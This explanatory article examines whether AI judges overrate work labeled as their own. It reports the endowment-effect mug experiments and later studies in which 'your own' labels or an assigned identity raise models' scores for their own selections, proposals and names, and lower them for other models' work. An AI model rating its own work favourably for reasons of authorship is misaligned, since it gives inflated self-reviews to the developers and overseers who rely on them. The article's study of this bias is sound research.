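# Ownership Biases in AI Self-Critique: Do Models Overrate Their Own Proposals?

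## How language models judge their own work

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Assistants built on these models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, produce essays, plans and computer code. Developers and users also ask them to assess such work, and researchers call a model in that role a judge. The judge is often the same model that did the writing. For example, a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands with little supervision) may change a program and then review the change before anyone else looks at it.

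People have well-documented biases towards their own things. They put a higher price on what they own, think better of what they worked hard for, and mark down other people's ideas. A judge has an ownership bias if it rates an item more favourably when the item is presented as its own than when the identical item is presented as someone else's or without an author. Language models own nothing but learned to write from people who own things, so it isn't obvious in advance whether they should have this bias.

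### What a model can see of its past work

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each tagged with a role that identifies its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists five kinds: system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages, assistant messages generated by the model, and tool messages with output from other programs. The system message normally comes first and holds standing instructions, sometimes including the model's name. User and assistant messages then alternate. The assistant tag distinguishes the model's earlier replies from everything that people and other programs put into the conversation.

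The model's only memory of the exchange is the history included in the request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who send requests to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the program sends the whole history again with each new request. If the program leaves out an earlier reply, the model has no record of it when generating the next one.

The record can also be false, because both companies let developers write assistant messages that the model never produced. Anthropic's guide does this in its sample code. Researchers often move a model's draft into the user's message, or put someone else's draft in the model's turn, to see whether the rating of the same draft changes. For Claude models after the 4.5 generation, the interface rejects requests that end with a partial assistant message for the model to continue, but it still accepts developer-written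 assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

Gaps are common too. ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. Many current models also reason privately before they answer, and this reasoning can be lost. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, another guide for programmers, Claude can build on its reasoning from earlier turns only if the program sends that reasoning back, and if a different model takes over partway through, the interface drops any reasoning the new model can't read. A model reviewing its own code may therefore have the code without any of the reasoning behind it.

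If the developer removes the record and shows the same model its old draft as plain text in a new conversation, the writing itself is the only remaining clue to authorship. Models' ability to use that clue has improved quickly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models fell short of a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text. Most of them rarely answered yes, and their guesses at which of ten models had written a given text were close to chance. A year later, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the strongest models named the right company for about 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. These models recognise a company's style more than an individual model's. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A Claude model today could well recognise an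 unsigned essay as Claude's without knowing whether it or another Claude model wrote it.

Models can also recognize their own text without being asked to. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain several open models were about each next fragment of different texts. After the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, uncertainty was three to four times lower on the model's own output than on outside text, and placing the text in an assistant turn lowered it further. One of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, could also report that somebody else had written the opening of its answer, by comparing that opening with the answer it would have given to the user's question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of earlier internal activity. The model works out its intended answer from the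 question in the record, so this is not a memory that outlasts the conversation, but the model may still notice that a planted draft is not its own. The models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested were much less capable than the best models of the time, and neither result shows that such signals affect a judge's scores.

A judge can learn that a draft is its own from a statement ("you wrote this"), from the draft's position in its own turn, or from the style. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) calls the statement an explicit cue and the position an implicit one. Its sample prompts for reviewing a code patch look only slightly different from each other. In one version, the user asks for a patch and a correctness score in a single reply. In another, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn and the user asks for a rating of "the above patch". In the baseline, a user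 in a new conversation presents "a proposed code patch" and names no author. A developer might choose among these for convenience or cost, because a follow-up question can reuse computation the model has already done on the conversation.

### Scoring, ranking and revising

In the simplest form of self-assessment, a model gives its own work a score, in response to a prompt such as "Rate the correctness of this patch from 1 to 10." Companies use these scores in training. They sample many answers, have a model grade them, and adjust the model being trained so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the grader is the same model or a closely related one, a bias toward its own habits strengthens those habits.

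In ranking, a model compares several texts, such as three blog posts, and picks the best. Applications use ranking to choose which of several generated drafts to show the user, and researchers use it to compare models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each voted on texts by all three with the names removed. Each gave its own work between 45% and 50% of its votes, compared with the third it would have received in an even split.

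A bias can inflate a model's scores without changing its ranking of the candidates. If a model favours one draft by half a point, the ranking stays the same when the drafts are three points apart, but the favoured draft wins when they are a quarter of a point apart. The ranking also stays the same when the bias applies equally to every candidate, so a model choosing among five of its own drafts in a fresh context could overrate all five and still pick the right one. The bias can change the ranking when one candidate has a special status, for example because the model has already put it forward as its answer.

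In revision, a model decides what to change in its draft, for example by accepting or rejecting a proposed edit. Coding agents do this when they check a patch and decide whether it needs more work. Self-refinement repeats the task in a loop, with the model criticising its own draft, rewriting it and starting again. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested the accept-or-reject decision using drafts that broke an instruction a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals. The program had confirmed that each proposed edit fixed the fault, so the model's decision could be compared with a fact instead of another model's opinion.

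How much a model favours its own work may depend as much on the task as on the model. Guey and Bougault sort earlier research by task and find favouritism clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text. It looks weaker when models choose among candidate answers, so a result from one task provides little evidence about another.

### Ownership bias, self-preference and overconfidence

A judge scores the same draft of a grant proposal in two separate conversations, with prompts that differ by only one phrase. It gives the draft 7.4 out of 10 when the prompt calls it "yours" and 6.9 when the prompt calls it "another's".

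Ownership bias = 7.4 − 6.9 = 0.5

Both scores are for the same draft, so its quality cannot explain the gap between them. The gap could still be due to chance, since a model may score the same text differently on two runs, so experimenters repeat the comparison over many items and average the results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. Each item was a set of 20 one-sentence story ingredients, chosen from a common pool so that prose style could not reveal which model had selected them. Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and whether the label was true made no measurable difference.

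A gap of 0.5 doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. Suppose the judge gives the same proposal 7.1 when the prompt names no author. Then the label "yours" raised the score by 0.3 and the label "another's" lowered it by 0.2, so part of the gap came from harshness towards other authors' work. If expert readers would also have given the proposal 7.4, the judge scored it accurately when it was labeled "yours" and underrated it when it was labeled "another's". To show that a model overrates its own work, a researcher needs an outside standard of quality as well as the pair of labels.

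Self-preference is a looser notion and easier to find. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, define it as a judge preferring its own answers to those of other models or people. A judge that gives its own proposals 7.4 on average and its rivals' proposals 6.5 has a self-preference of 0.9, but because the proposals differ, its own may be better. Chae and colleagues found a similar case when they removed the labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections more than a point above other models', the widest gap of the ten models, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

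A model that writes well may prefer its own drafts because they are better, even if authorship labels don't affect its scores. Labels can also affect scores without producing such a preference, since a weak writer may add half a point to anything labeled as its own and still rank its drafts last.

Overconfidence differs from ownership bias because it need not depend on who wrote the work. A judge that gives 9 out of 10 to a patch that fails its tests is overconfident about the patch, but if it gives the same score whoever it is told wrote the patch, it has no ownership bias. The usual measure of overconfidence compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and it can also show that a model is underconfident. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name the human author of a text and say how sure they were, Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident on recent public texts, reporting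 17% confidence on average and answering correctly 27% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did very poorly but reported the highest average confidence of the models tested. A developer who notices that a model overrates its own answers can't conclude that authorship is the reason without also having the model judge the same answers under another name.

### Three human biases and what each would need

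The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it. A common explanation is that giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

Effort justification means valuing an outcome more because it took effort or hardship to reach. The classic account is that people feel foolish when their effort leads to a poor result, and they relieve that discomfort by thinking better of the result.

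Not-invented-here bias is the habit of undervaluing ideas, tools or advice because they come from outside. Engineers and managers use the phrase for teams that rebuild something they could have borrowed, but individuals show the bias too.

| Bias | Trigger in people | Nearest equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment effect | Possession of the thing | Words such as "your draft", or a draft in the model's own turn |
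| Effort justification | Work or hardship the person remembers | Long reasoning, failed attempts and tool use still visible in the record |
| Not-invented-here bias | An idea's outside origin | A label that credits the idea to another model or person |

None of the usual explanations fits a language model well. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) list reasons not to expect self-love in a model: it is widely assumed not to be sentient, it never had to compete for survival as animals did, and it had no childhood in which to form an identity. But a model could pick up the behaviour without the motive. People often praise what is theirs and defend what they did in their writing, and a model trained to continue such writing might continue that pattern too.

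Their own results favour the second view, at least for names. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to pair each word with one of two model names. GPT-4o, accessed through the API with a system prompt that didn't mention its identity, showed no preference between GPT and Gemini. When a line was added telling it that it was ChatGPT, about 94% of its pairings favoured GPT. When the line said it was the competing model, almost none did. The experiment tested names rather than drafts, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the results suggest that a sentence in a model's context could take the place of ownership, even though the model owns nothing.

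The endowment effect would carry over to language models only if labeling something as a model's own raised the value the model puts on it, even though the model loses nothing by giving it up. A higher score for a draft labeled "your draft" would be a loose analogue. The strict version concerns prices, and would require a model to ask more to sell an item than it offers to buy it.

Effort justification is harder to demonstrate in a model, which feels no strain during a long calculation and can respond to past effort only if signs of it remain in the conversation. A fair test would keep the finished work identical and vary only the visible effort behind it. Without that control, a higher rating might be reasonable, because answers that took more work are often better.

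A model shows not-invented-here bias if it rates the same idea lower when the idea is credited to an outsider. This is hard to test in a chat because outside ideas usually arrive in the user's message, and OpenAI trains its models to treat users' instructions as carrying authority and the assistant's own earlier messages as carrying none. Unlike a colleague's suggestion in an office, a user's suggestion therefore comes with added pressure to accept it, so a model could distrust outside ideas and still go along with the user's. Experimenters would get a better test by quoting the idea as a third party's and asking the model to rate it.

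## The endowment effect: does owning something raise its value?

Standard economic theory assumes that a thing is worth about the same to someone whether or not they own it, so the lowest price at which a person would sell a mug should be close to the highest price they would pay for one. Thaler (1980), in *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice*, reported that the two prices can be far apart and named the pattern the endowment effect. In one case, people demanded ten to a hundred times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize in economics, dates his project of bringing psychology into economics to the 1980 article.

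Some economists suspected that the gap came from bargaining habits. Sellers tend to ask for more than they would accept and buyers tend to offer less than they would pay, and experience in a real market might break these habits. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested this idea with coffee mugs.

### The mug experiments

In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University took part in a series of markets, half as sellers and half as buyers. Each student marked whether they would trade at each price on a list, and the experimenters calculated the price at which supply met demand. The first three markets were for tokens, which had a different cash value for each student. Then the experimenters gave mugs, priced at $6 in the campus bookstore, to the students in every other seat and held four markets for the mugs. Afterwards,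 they picked one of these four at random and carried out its trades.

Seating determined which students got a mug, and it had nothing to do with how much they liked mugs. About half of the 22 students who liked mugs most should therefore have started without one, and about 11 mugs should have changed hands. The token markets matched this prediction almost exactly, with 12, 11 and 10 trades, but the mug markets had only 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median seller wanted $5.25 for a mug in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 at first and $2.25 after that. Bargaining habits or confusion about the forms would have reduced trade in tokens too, so they can't explain the difference.

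In a later experiment with 59 students at Simon Fraser University, the experimenters drew the price at random after everyone had filled in their forms, so nobody could get a better price by misstating what the mug was worth to them. Sellers still asked for more than twice what buyers offered.

Two more experiments added a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they wanted a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers faced the same outcomes, since both would go home with either a mug or the cash.

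| Mug experiment | Median seller | Median chooser | Median buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell, market price (last round) | $5.25 | – | $2.25 |
| Simon Fraser, random price | $5.75 | – | $2.25 |
| Simon Fraser, with choosers | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| British Columbia, with choosers and price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The choosers' valuations were much closer to the buyers' than to the sellers', so most of the gap came from reluctance to sell. The effect also appears without money. In an experiment by Knetsch that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 89% of a class given mugs kept them when offered chocolate bars in exchange. Only 10% of a class given the chocolate swapped it for a mug. In a third class, which was offered a choice between the two, 56% took the mug.

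The higher valuation appeared as soon as people received the object, before they had time to grow fond of it. Informal pilot tests suggested the effect was more consistent when people physically held the object than when they had only a right to receive it later. The researchers expected no effect for goods that people hold only to resell, such as the tokens, just as someone who trades a $5 bill for $6 doesn't feel a loss.

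### Loss, self or procedure

Kahneman and colleagues attributed the gap to loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses. Sellers treat giving up the mug as a loss, while buyers and choosers treat getting one as a gain. This accounts for the choosers' low valuations and for the normal trade in tokens. But sellers, unlike choosers, also own the mug, and people may think better of a thing simply because it is theirs.

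Beggan (1992) found such an effect when nobody had to sell anything. Participants rated several objects, including an insulating sleeve for cold drinks, and those who had received the sleeve as a gift found it more attractive than those who hadn't. Beggan called this the mere ownership effect. Longer exposure to the object didn't account for it, and it was stronger after people failed at a task, which suggests that thinking well of one's possessions helps protect one's self-image.

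*Bad riddance or good rubbish?* (Morewedge, Shu and colleagues, 2009) separated the effect of owning an item from the effect of losing it, and found that owning a mug raised the price people put on an identical one even when they were not giving up their own. In the first experiment, some of the buyers already owned a mug identical to the one for sale. They would not lose a mug in the trade, and a second identical mug should if anything be worth less than the first, yet they offered as much as sellers demanded. The second experiment used brokers, who traded mugs on behalf of other people. Brokers for buyers and brokers for sellers agreed on the price, but both traded at higher prices when they owned a mug like the one they were trading.

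The endowment effect seems to depend more on feeling that a thing is one's own than on legally owning it. Reb and Connolly, in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, varied separately whether people held an object and whether they formally owned it. Holding the object raised their valuations, while formal ownership alone made no reliable difference.

Weaver and Frederick, in a 2012 paper described on the research blog Data Colada, instead attribute the gap to a dislike of bad deals. Suppose a mug costs $6 in shops but is worth only $3 to a particular student. The student won't pay more than $3 for the mug, but if they already own it, they are reluctant to sell it for $3 because everyone knows it costs $6. Their buying and selling prices differ even though owning the mug hasn't made them like it more.

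Plott and Zeiler traced the gap between selling and buying prices to experimental procedure. In a 2005 study they trained participants in how the random-price method works, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. In 2007 they got a similar result for swaps between two goods by using neutral language and removing hints that the experimenter had chosen the object as a gift. Their results show that an experimenter's wording can produce or remove much of the effect, though they don't rule out that ownership sometimes matters.

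Trading experience also changes the endowment effect. At a sports-card show, List (2003) gave people one of two pieces of memorabilia at random and then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Around 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with around 23% of ordinary visitors. Dealers might have chosen the job because they were already less attached to goods, so List (2011) randomly assigned people to gain extra trading experience and found that it weakened the effect. Participants in the mug markets showed no such learning, but those markets lasted only four or five rounds, and dealers are used to treating goods as stock.

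### Asking a model for two prices

The usual test on a language model copies the mug experiment in words. In one conversation, the researcher tells the model that it owns an object and asks for the lowest price it would accept. In another, the researcher describes the same object, tells the model that it doesn't own it, and asks for the highest price it would pay. The conversations are separate because a model that saw both questions could make its answers agree. The researcher repeats both questions for many objects and subtracts the average buying price from the average selling price, and a positive difference matches the human pattern.

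Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, ran an early test of the endowment effect without prices, because GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was reluctant to answer questions about money. They asked it to take the perspective of a coin collector who had found a rare coin two years earlier, had just found an identical one, and had agreed to give one to a museum. The model kept the older coin in 37 of 40 trials, and people given nearly the same prompt did so in 34 of 40 cases. The model's most common reason was the older coin's "sentimental value", while people mostly mentioned attachment or nostalgia.

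The collector owns both coins, though, so the test compares long ownership with short ownership rather than owning with not owning. The model is also answering for someone else, so it could correctly say that collectors get attached to their coins without being attached to anything itself. Suri and colleagues suggest that patterns in language may be enough to produce the effect without the feelings behind it.

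A year later came a much larger test. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put 20 models through tests of 30 human biases, set in 200 business scenarios such as a manager deciding on a drug trial. For the endowment effect, the model stated the least it would accept for an asset and the most it would pay for the same asset, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The score is the difference divided by the larger answer:

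Score = (selling answer − buying answer) ÷ larger of the two

GPT-4o scored 0.06. By the same formula, the median prices in the random-price mug experiment give (5.75 − 2.25) ÷ 5.75, or about 0.61. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's score is an average over many business scenarios, while the mug figure comes from the median prices for a single mug. Still, the effect was small in GPT-4o, and across all 20 models the endowment effect ranked 27th of the 30 biases.

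*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) returned to ordinary goods and dollar prices. It tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on objects including a notebook, an umbrella and a mug. Without any attempt to influence the model's mood, the gap was negative in every model tested. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, would sell for $5.17 on average but would pay $7.89, a score of about −0.34 on the formula above.

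The researchers first checked whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. In one version of the selling prompt, the owner wants to be rid of the item, and in another, the item was an unexpected gift and someone else asks to buy it. Qwen3-4B's selling price was $3.84 in the first version and $4.13 in the second, both lower than the original $5.17 and far below the buying price. Making the model act sad or disgusted, through the prompt or by altering its internal activity, did not help either. Tak and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be so considerate that they name a fair price instead of looking after their own interests.

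These models were small, and the best models of late 2026 may answer differently. But the result is hard to explain by memorization, because textbooks on the subject cover the mug experiment, and a model reproducing its training data would have given a higher price as a seller, not a lower one.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested another kind of endowment on four families of models, using auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in these auctions is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The models bid an average of 2.67 too low, and the average shortfall grew to 3.40 when the prompt gave them a starting sum and described payment as a deduction "from your endowment". *Engineering Simplicity* calls this the opposite of what a naive reading of loss aversion predicts. But the models owned money rather than the item for sale, and reluctance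 to part with money would also lower their bids, so the result reveals little about owning an object.

### What a hypothetical price measures

When a student in the mug experiment wrote $5.75, the answer could decide whether they kept the mug or sold it. A model's answer of $5.17 has no such consequence. Hypothetical questions aren't always a problem, since students traded tokens sensibly even when no money changed hands, but the experimenters had told each student what the token was worth. A model isn't told what a mug is worth to it, and it has no use for one.

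The number must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps the model's estimate of the shop price, a guess at what a typical person would say, or a figure that seems fair to the other side. A negative gap could even be a sensible estimate of market prices, because unused gifts often resell for less than the shop price. None of the three tests can distinguish between these possibilities. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces the general problem to Horton (2023), who used models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments and asked what a model's behaviour in such a setting is evidence of.

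Other experiments give some support to the fair-price explanation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that models, like people, often reject low offers as unfair unless prompted to maximise their own gain.

Researchers can also infer a price from choices instead of asking for one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models make many choices between travel options on a user's behalf, then used the choices to estimate how much extra the models would pay for each feature. If a model is equally likely to pick a plain room and a room with a view that costs $20 more, the implied value of the view is $20. An endowment test could use the same method by telling the model that the user already holds one of the two bookings.

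A model's stated values may not match its choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing money. The ratings were systematic but only partly matched the models' choices, and they followed a different curve when the models could compare them with other ratings. A stated value may therefore depend on what else is in the conversation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that even a consistent pattern in behavioural tests of this kind wouldn't reveal its cause.

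### From mugs to drafts

A model that critiques its own draft keeps the draft whatever score it gives, so even a strongly loss-averse model would have little reason to inflate the score.

It is also unclear how loss-averse models are. Tak and colleagues found little sign of loss aversion when they offered Qwen3 coin-flip bets, while *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found weaker loss aversion than people show. In the tests by Malberg and colleagues, loss aversion ranked seventh of the 30 biases, far above the endowment effect. But their test offered a choice between a sure gain and a coin flip that would either pay more than twice that gain or lose an amount equal to it. Anyone who dislikes risk might take the sure gain even without loss aversion, and if the coin flip pays less than three times the sure gain, the sure gain is also worth more on average.

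Revision comes closer to a real loss, because accepting an edit means giving up the existing text, much as Knetsch's students had to give up a mug to get the chocolate. A loss-averse model might therefore keep its first version. The tests by Malberg and colleagues don't generally support this. When the prompt described one of two options as the current state, the models on average preferred the other.

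The bad-deal explanation applies even less, since a draft has no market price. Plott and Zeiler's warning about procedure does apply. A model might take a phrase such as "your draft" as a cue to how the user expects an author to behave, and respond with pride or modesty.

Association with the self is the explanation that best fits self-critique, because it requires neither a sale nor a loss. Beggan's participants only rated an object, as a model does when it judges a proposal. Lehr and colleagues' experiment with model names suggests that one line in a prompt can give a model something like a self to favour.

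The mug prices from models don't support this explanation, since models gave lower prices when told that they owned the mug. But the same prompts also made the model a seller, and a tendency to set fair prices could have hidden a small preference for things it owned. A model version of Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment would separate owning from selling by telling a buyer that it already owns an identical mug. A mug in a prompt also has a much weaker connection to a model than a text the model wrote, and people put extra value on things they made themselves.

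The two explanations make different predictions about a judge in a fresh context, which has nothing to give up. Telling the judge "you wrote this" should raise the score it gives if the effect comes from association with the self, but not if it comes from loss aversion.

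## What happens when a model is told that a text is its own

Researchers can easily change only the stated author of a piece of work when testing a model, but this is difficult with people, who tend to remember what they wrote. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) did it with a trick that about half of their participants did not notice.

### People and their own arguments in disguise

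The experimenters gave five short logic problems to 237 people recruited online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote a reason. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and a reason credited to another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the experimenters falsely told participants that they had chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and reason as somebody else's.

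Afterwards 53% said they had noticed something, though only about a third of these could identify the right problem. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument and stuck with the answer they wrongly took to be theirs. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were not simply being contrary.

A second experiment, with 174 people, measured how critical people are while writing an argument. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they did so. Later, they saw their own argument presented as someone else's. Those who missed the switch had changed their answer to that problem 22% of the time while writing, and they dropped right answers about as often as wrong ones. They rejected 58% of the disguised arguments, and again rejected more of the bad ones (69%)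 than the good ones (43%).

These results call for caution because people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to spot the switch, so the results come from the weaker half of the sample. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also raises the possibility that some participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

The switch also changed both the supposed author and whether the argument agreed with the answer the participant was now defending. Trouche and colleagues point out that people check an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, even if authorship plays no part. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another test in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their ratings. The human result may therefore depend more on defending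 a position than on who supposedly wrote the argument. Experiments on models can separate the two, because a model acting as judge can score work without having taken a side.

### A blind round without writing style

In their experiment with story ingredients, Chae and colleagues used a fixed pool of 200 sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models each selected 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story and repeated the task 30 times, which produced 300 selections. No model wrote a story, so there was no prose style to recognise, but a simple statistical classifier still identified the right model for 51% of the selections, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

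In the first round, every model scored all 300 selections three times without seeing any labels. The scores ran from 1 to 7 and covered four qualities: originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average than their rivals', but the gap was statistically clear for only three, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two others clearly preferred their rivals' selections, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 0.90.

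These raw gaps mix bias with two other things, since some judges are stricter than others and some models choose better ingredients. The researchers separated them with a statistical model:

score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + selection

Here β₀ is the baseline score, and "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms, estimated from the data, adjust for how generous the judge is overall, how well the choosing model's selections usually score, and how well this particular selection scores. β_S is the number of points a judge adds to its own selection beyond what the other terms predict.

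With all ten judges included, β_S was 0.18. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between selections, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every quality. Even an unbiased judge that gives nearly everything a six will seem to favour its own selections whenever the other judges rate them poorly. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, β_S fell to 0.003. The only remaining effect was on originality, where judges rated their own selections slightly more harshly.

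Because the result depends so much on that exclusion, the researchers also ran the analysis with all ten judges and let the size of the self effect vary by judge. The average was still 0.18, but the margin of error now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so the true average could easily be zero. The judges varied widely around that average. The blind round therefore gives no sign of a bias that the ten models share, but some of them may still favour their own selections while others undervalue theirs.

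### Adding the label

For the second round, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model, which the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then rated the selections one at a time, each once with the label "your own selection" and once with the label "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The labels named no model, so that a model's reputation could not affect the ratings.

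| Who really made the selection | Average score when labeled the judge's own | Average score when labeled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The statistical model for this round separates the effect of the label from the effect of the true author:

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual) + judge + selection

"Label" is 1 when the prompt credits the selection to the judge, and "actual" is 1 when the judge really made it. The estimates were 0.43 for β_L, 0.02 for β_A and −0.01 for β_LA. The last of these would differ from zero if true labels raised scores more than false ones. A judge's own selection, correctly labeled, should score 4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92, which matches the table. Only the label's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. It ranged from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for how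 much the ingredients depended on each other. It was 0.53 for originality, though judges had tended to score their own selections lower on originality when they saw no labels.

The unlabeled scores from the first round show which of the two labels did the work. The answer differs between models, as these four examples illustrate:

| Judge | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" | Gap between the labels |
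|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other-label. Six followed Gemini's pattern, raising scores under the self-label and lowering them under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Averaged over the ten judges, "your own" added about 0.15 points and "another language model" subtracted about 0.28. Roughly two-thirds of the gap therefore came from lower scores for work labeled as another model's. A developer who saw only the gap could easily think it came mainly from judges overrating their own work.

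The judge may be penalizing the work because a machine was involved, not because it came from someone else. The label attributes the selection to a machine, and no condition credited the work to a person. However, machine authorship may not always count against a work. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked expert sources first, then other people, then language models, and unknown sources last.

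The self-label might also give the judge a reason to expect quality. The judge was told that it had earlier picked these ingredients "as most useful" for writing a story, and it could reasonably expect its own picks to do well by its standards. That assumption would have been wrong in this experiment, because the judge had already given both selections in the pair nearly the same score. But the judge could make this mistake simply by misreading the evidence, without any attachment to itself.

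### From story ingredients to research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled round with research proposals, which are closer to real work than picking story ingredients. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10 on a review form, first without labels and then with them. The labeled round again used pairs that each judge had rated about equally.

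| Quality scored | Effect of the self-label compared with the other-label |
|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Overall | +0.20 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

Again, the proposal's real author made no measurable difference. The label had a smaller effect than it had for the story ingredients, shifting ratings by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10 (about 2% of the range), compared with 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 (about 7%). Smoothing out the style with Haiku may have removed some real differences between the proposals, but it can't explain the label effect, because each proposal had the same text under both labels.

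If models simply gave extra points to anything labeled as their own, feasibility scores should have risen with the others, but they fell. Chae and colleagues conclude only that the direction of the bias depends on which quality the judge is scoring. One possible explanation is that the label prompts a model to write as an author might, enthusiastic about the idea and frank about the practical difficulties. The scores could still mislead a user choosing between proposals, because the overall score rose even though the model rated the plan less feasible.

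The researchers did not check their story rubric against human ratings, so we can't tell from the experiments which label makes the scores more accurate.

### Assigned identities

The labels in that study credited the work to the judge. Lehr and colleagues instead changed the judge's assigned identity in their word-pairing task with model names.

The study began when GPT-4o unexpectedly showed no preference for its own name through the programming interface. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had each favoured their own name over a rival's in 87% to 98% of pairings. The website gives the model a hidden instruction that includes its name, and without that instruction the model seemed not to know what it was. When asked which version of Claude they were, both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered Claude 2.0.

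The single sentence that changed GPT-4o's preference also worked on other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of pairings when told that it was Gemini, but in only 12% when told that it was Claude. Telling it that it was ChatGPT weakened its preference for Gemini over GPT from 99% of pairings to 56%, but did not reverse it. Models also favoured an invented model called Kingo when the prompt assigned them that identity, so they can't just have been repeating praise for famous products from their training data.

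The preference extended to associated companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings when it believed it was ChatGPT and in 10% when it was given the rival identity. The assigned identity had less effect on opinions about the companies' chief executives. Under either identity, the model usually favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Altman over Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The identity still shifted three of the four comparisons. Lehr and colleagues suspect that the models already had firmer associations with these well-known people.

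Pairing words with names involves nothing to assess and has no wrong answers, which may be why the effects are so much larger than the fractions of a point in the labeled round. But Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots, all of which had some link to the model's identity. Both groups of researchers conclude that self-preference depends on the stated identity and hardly at all on the true one.

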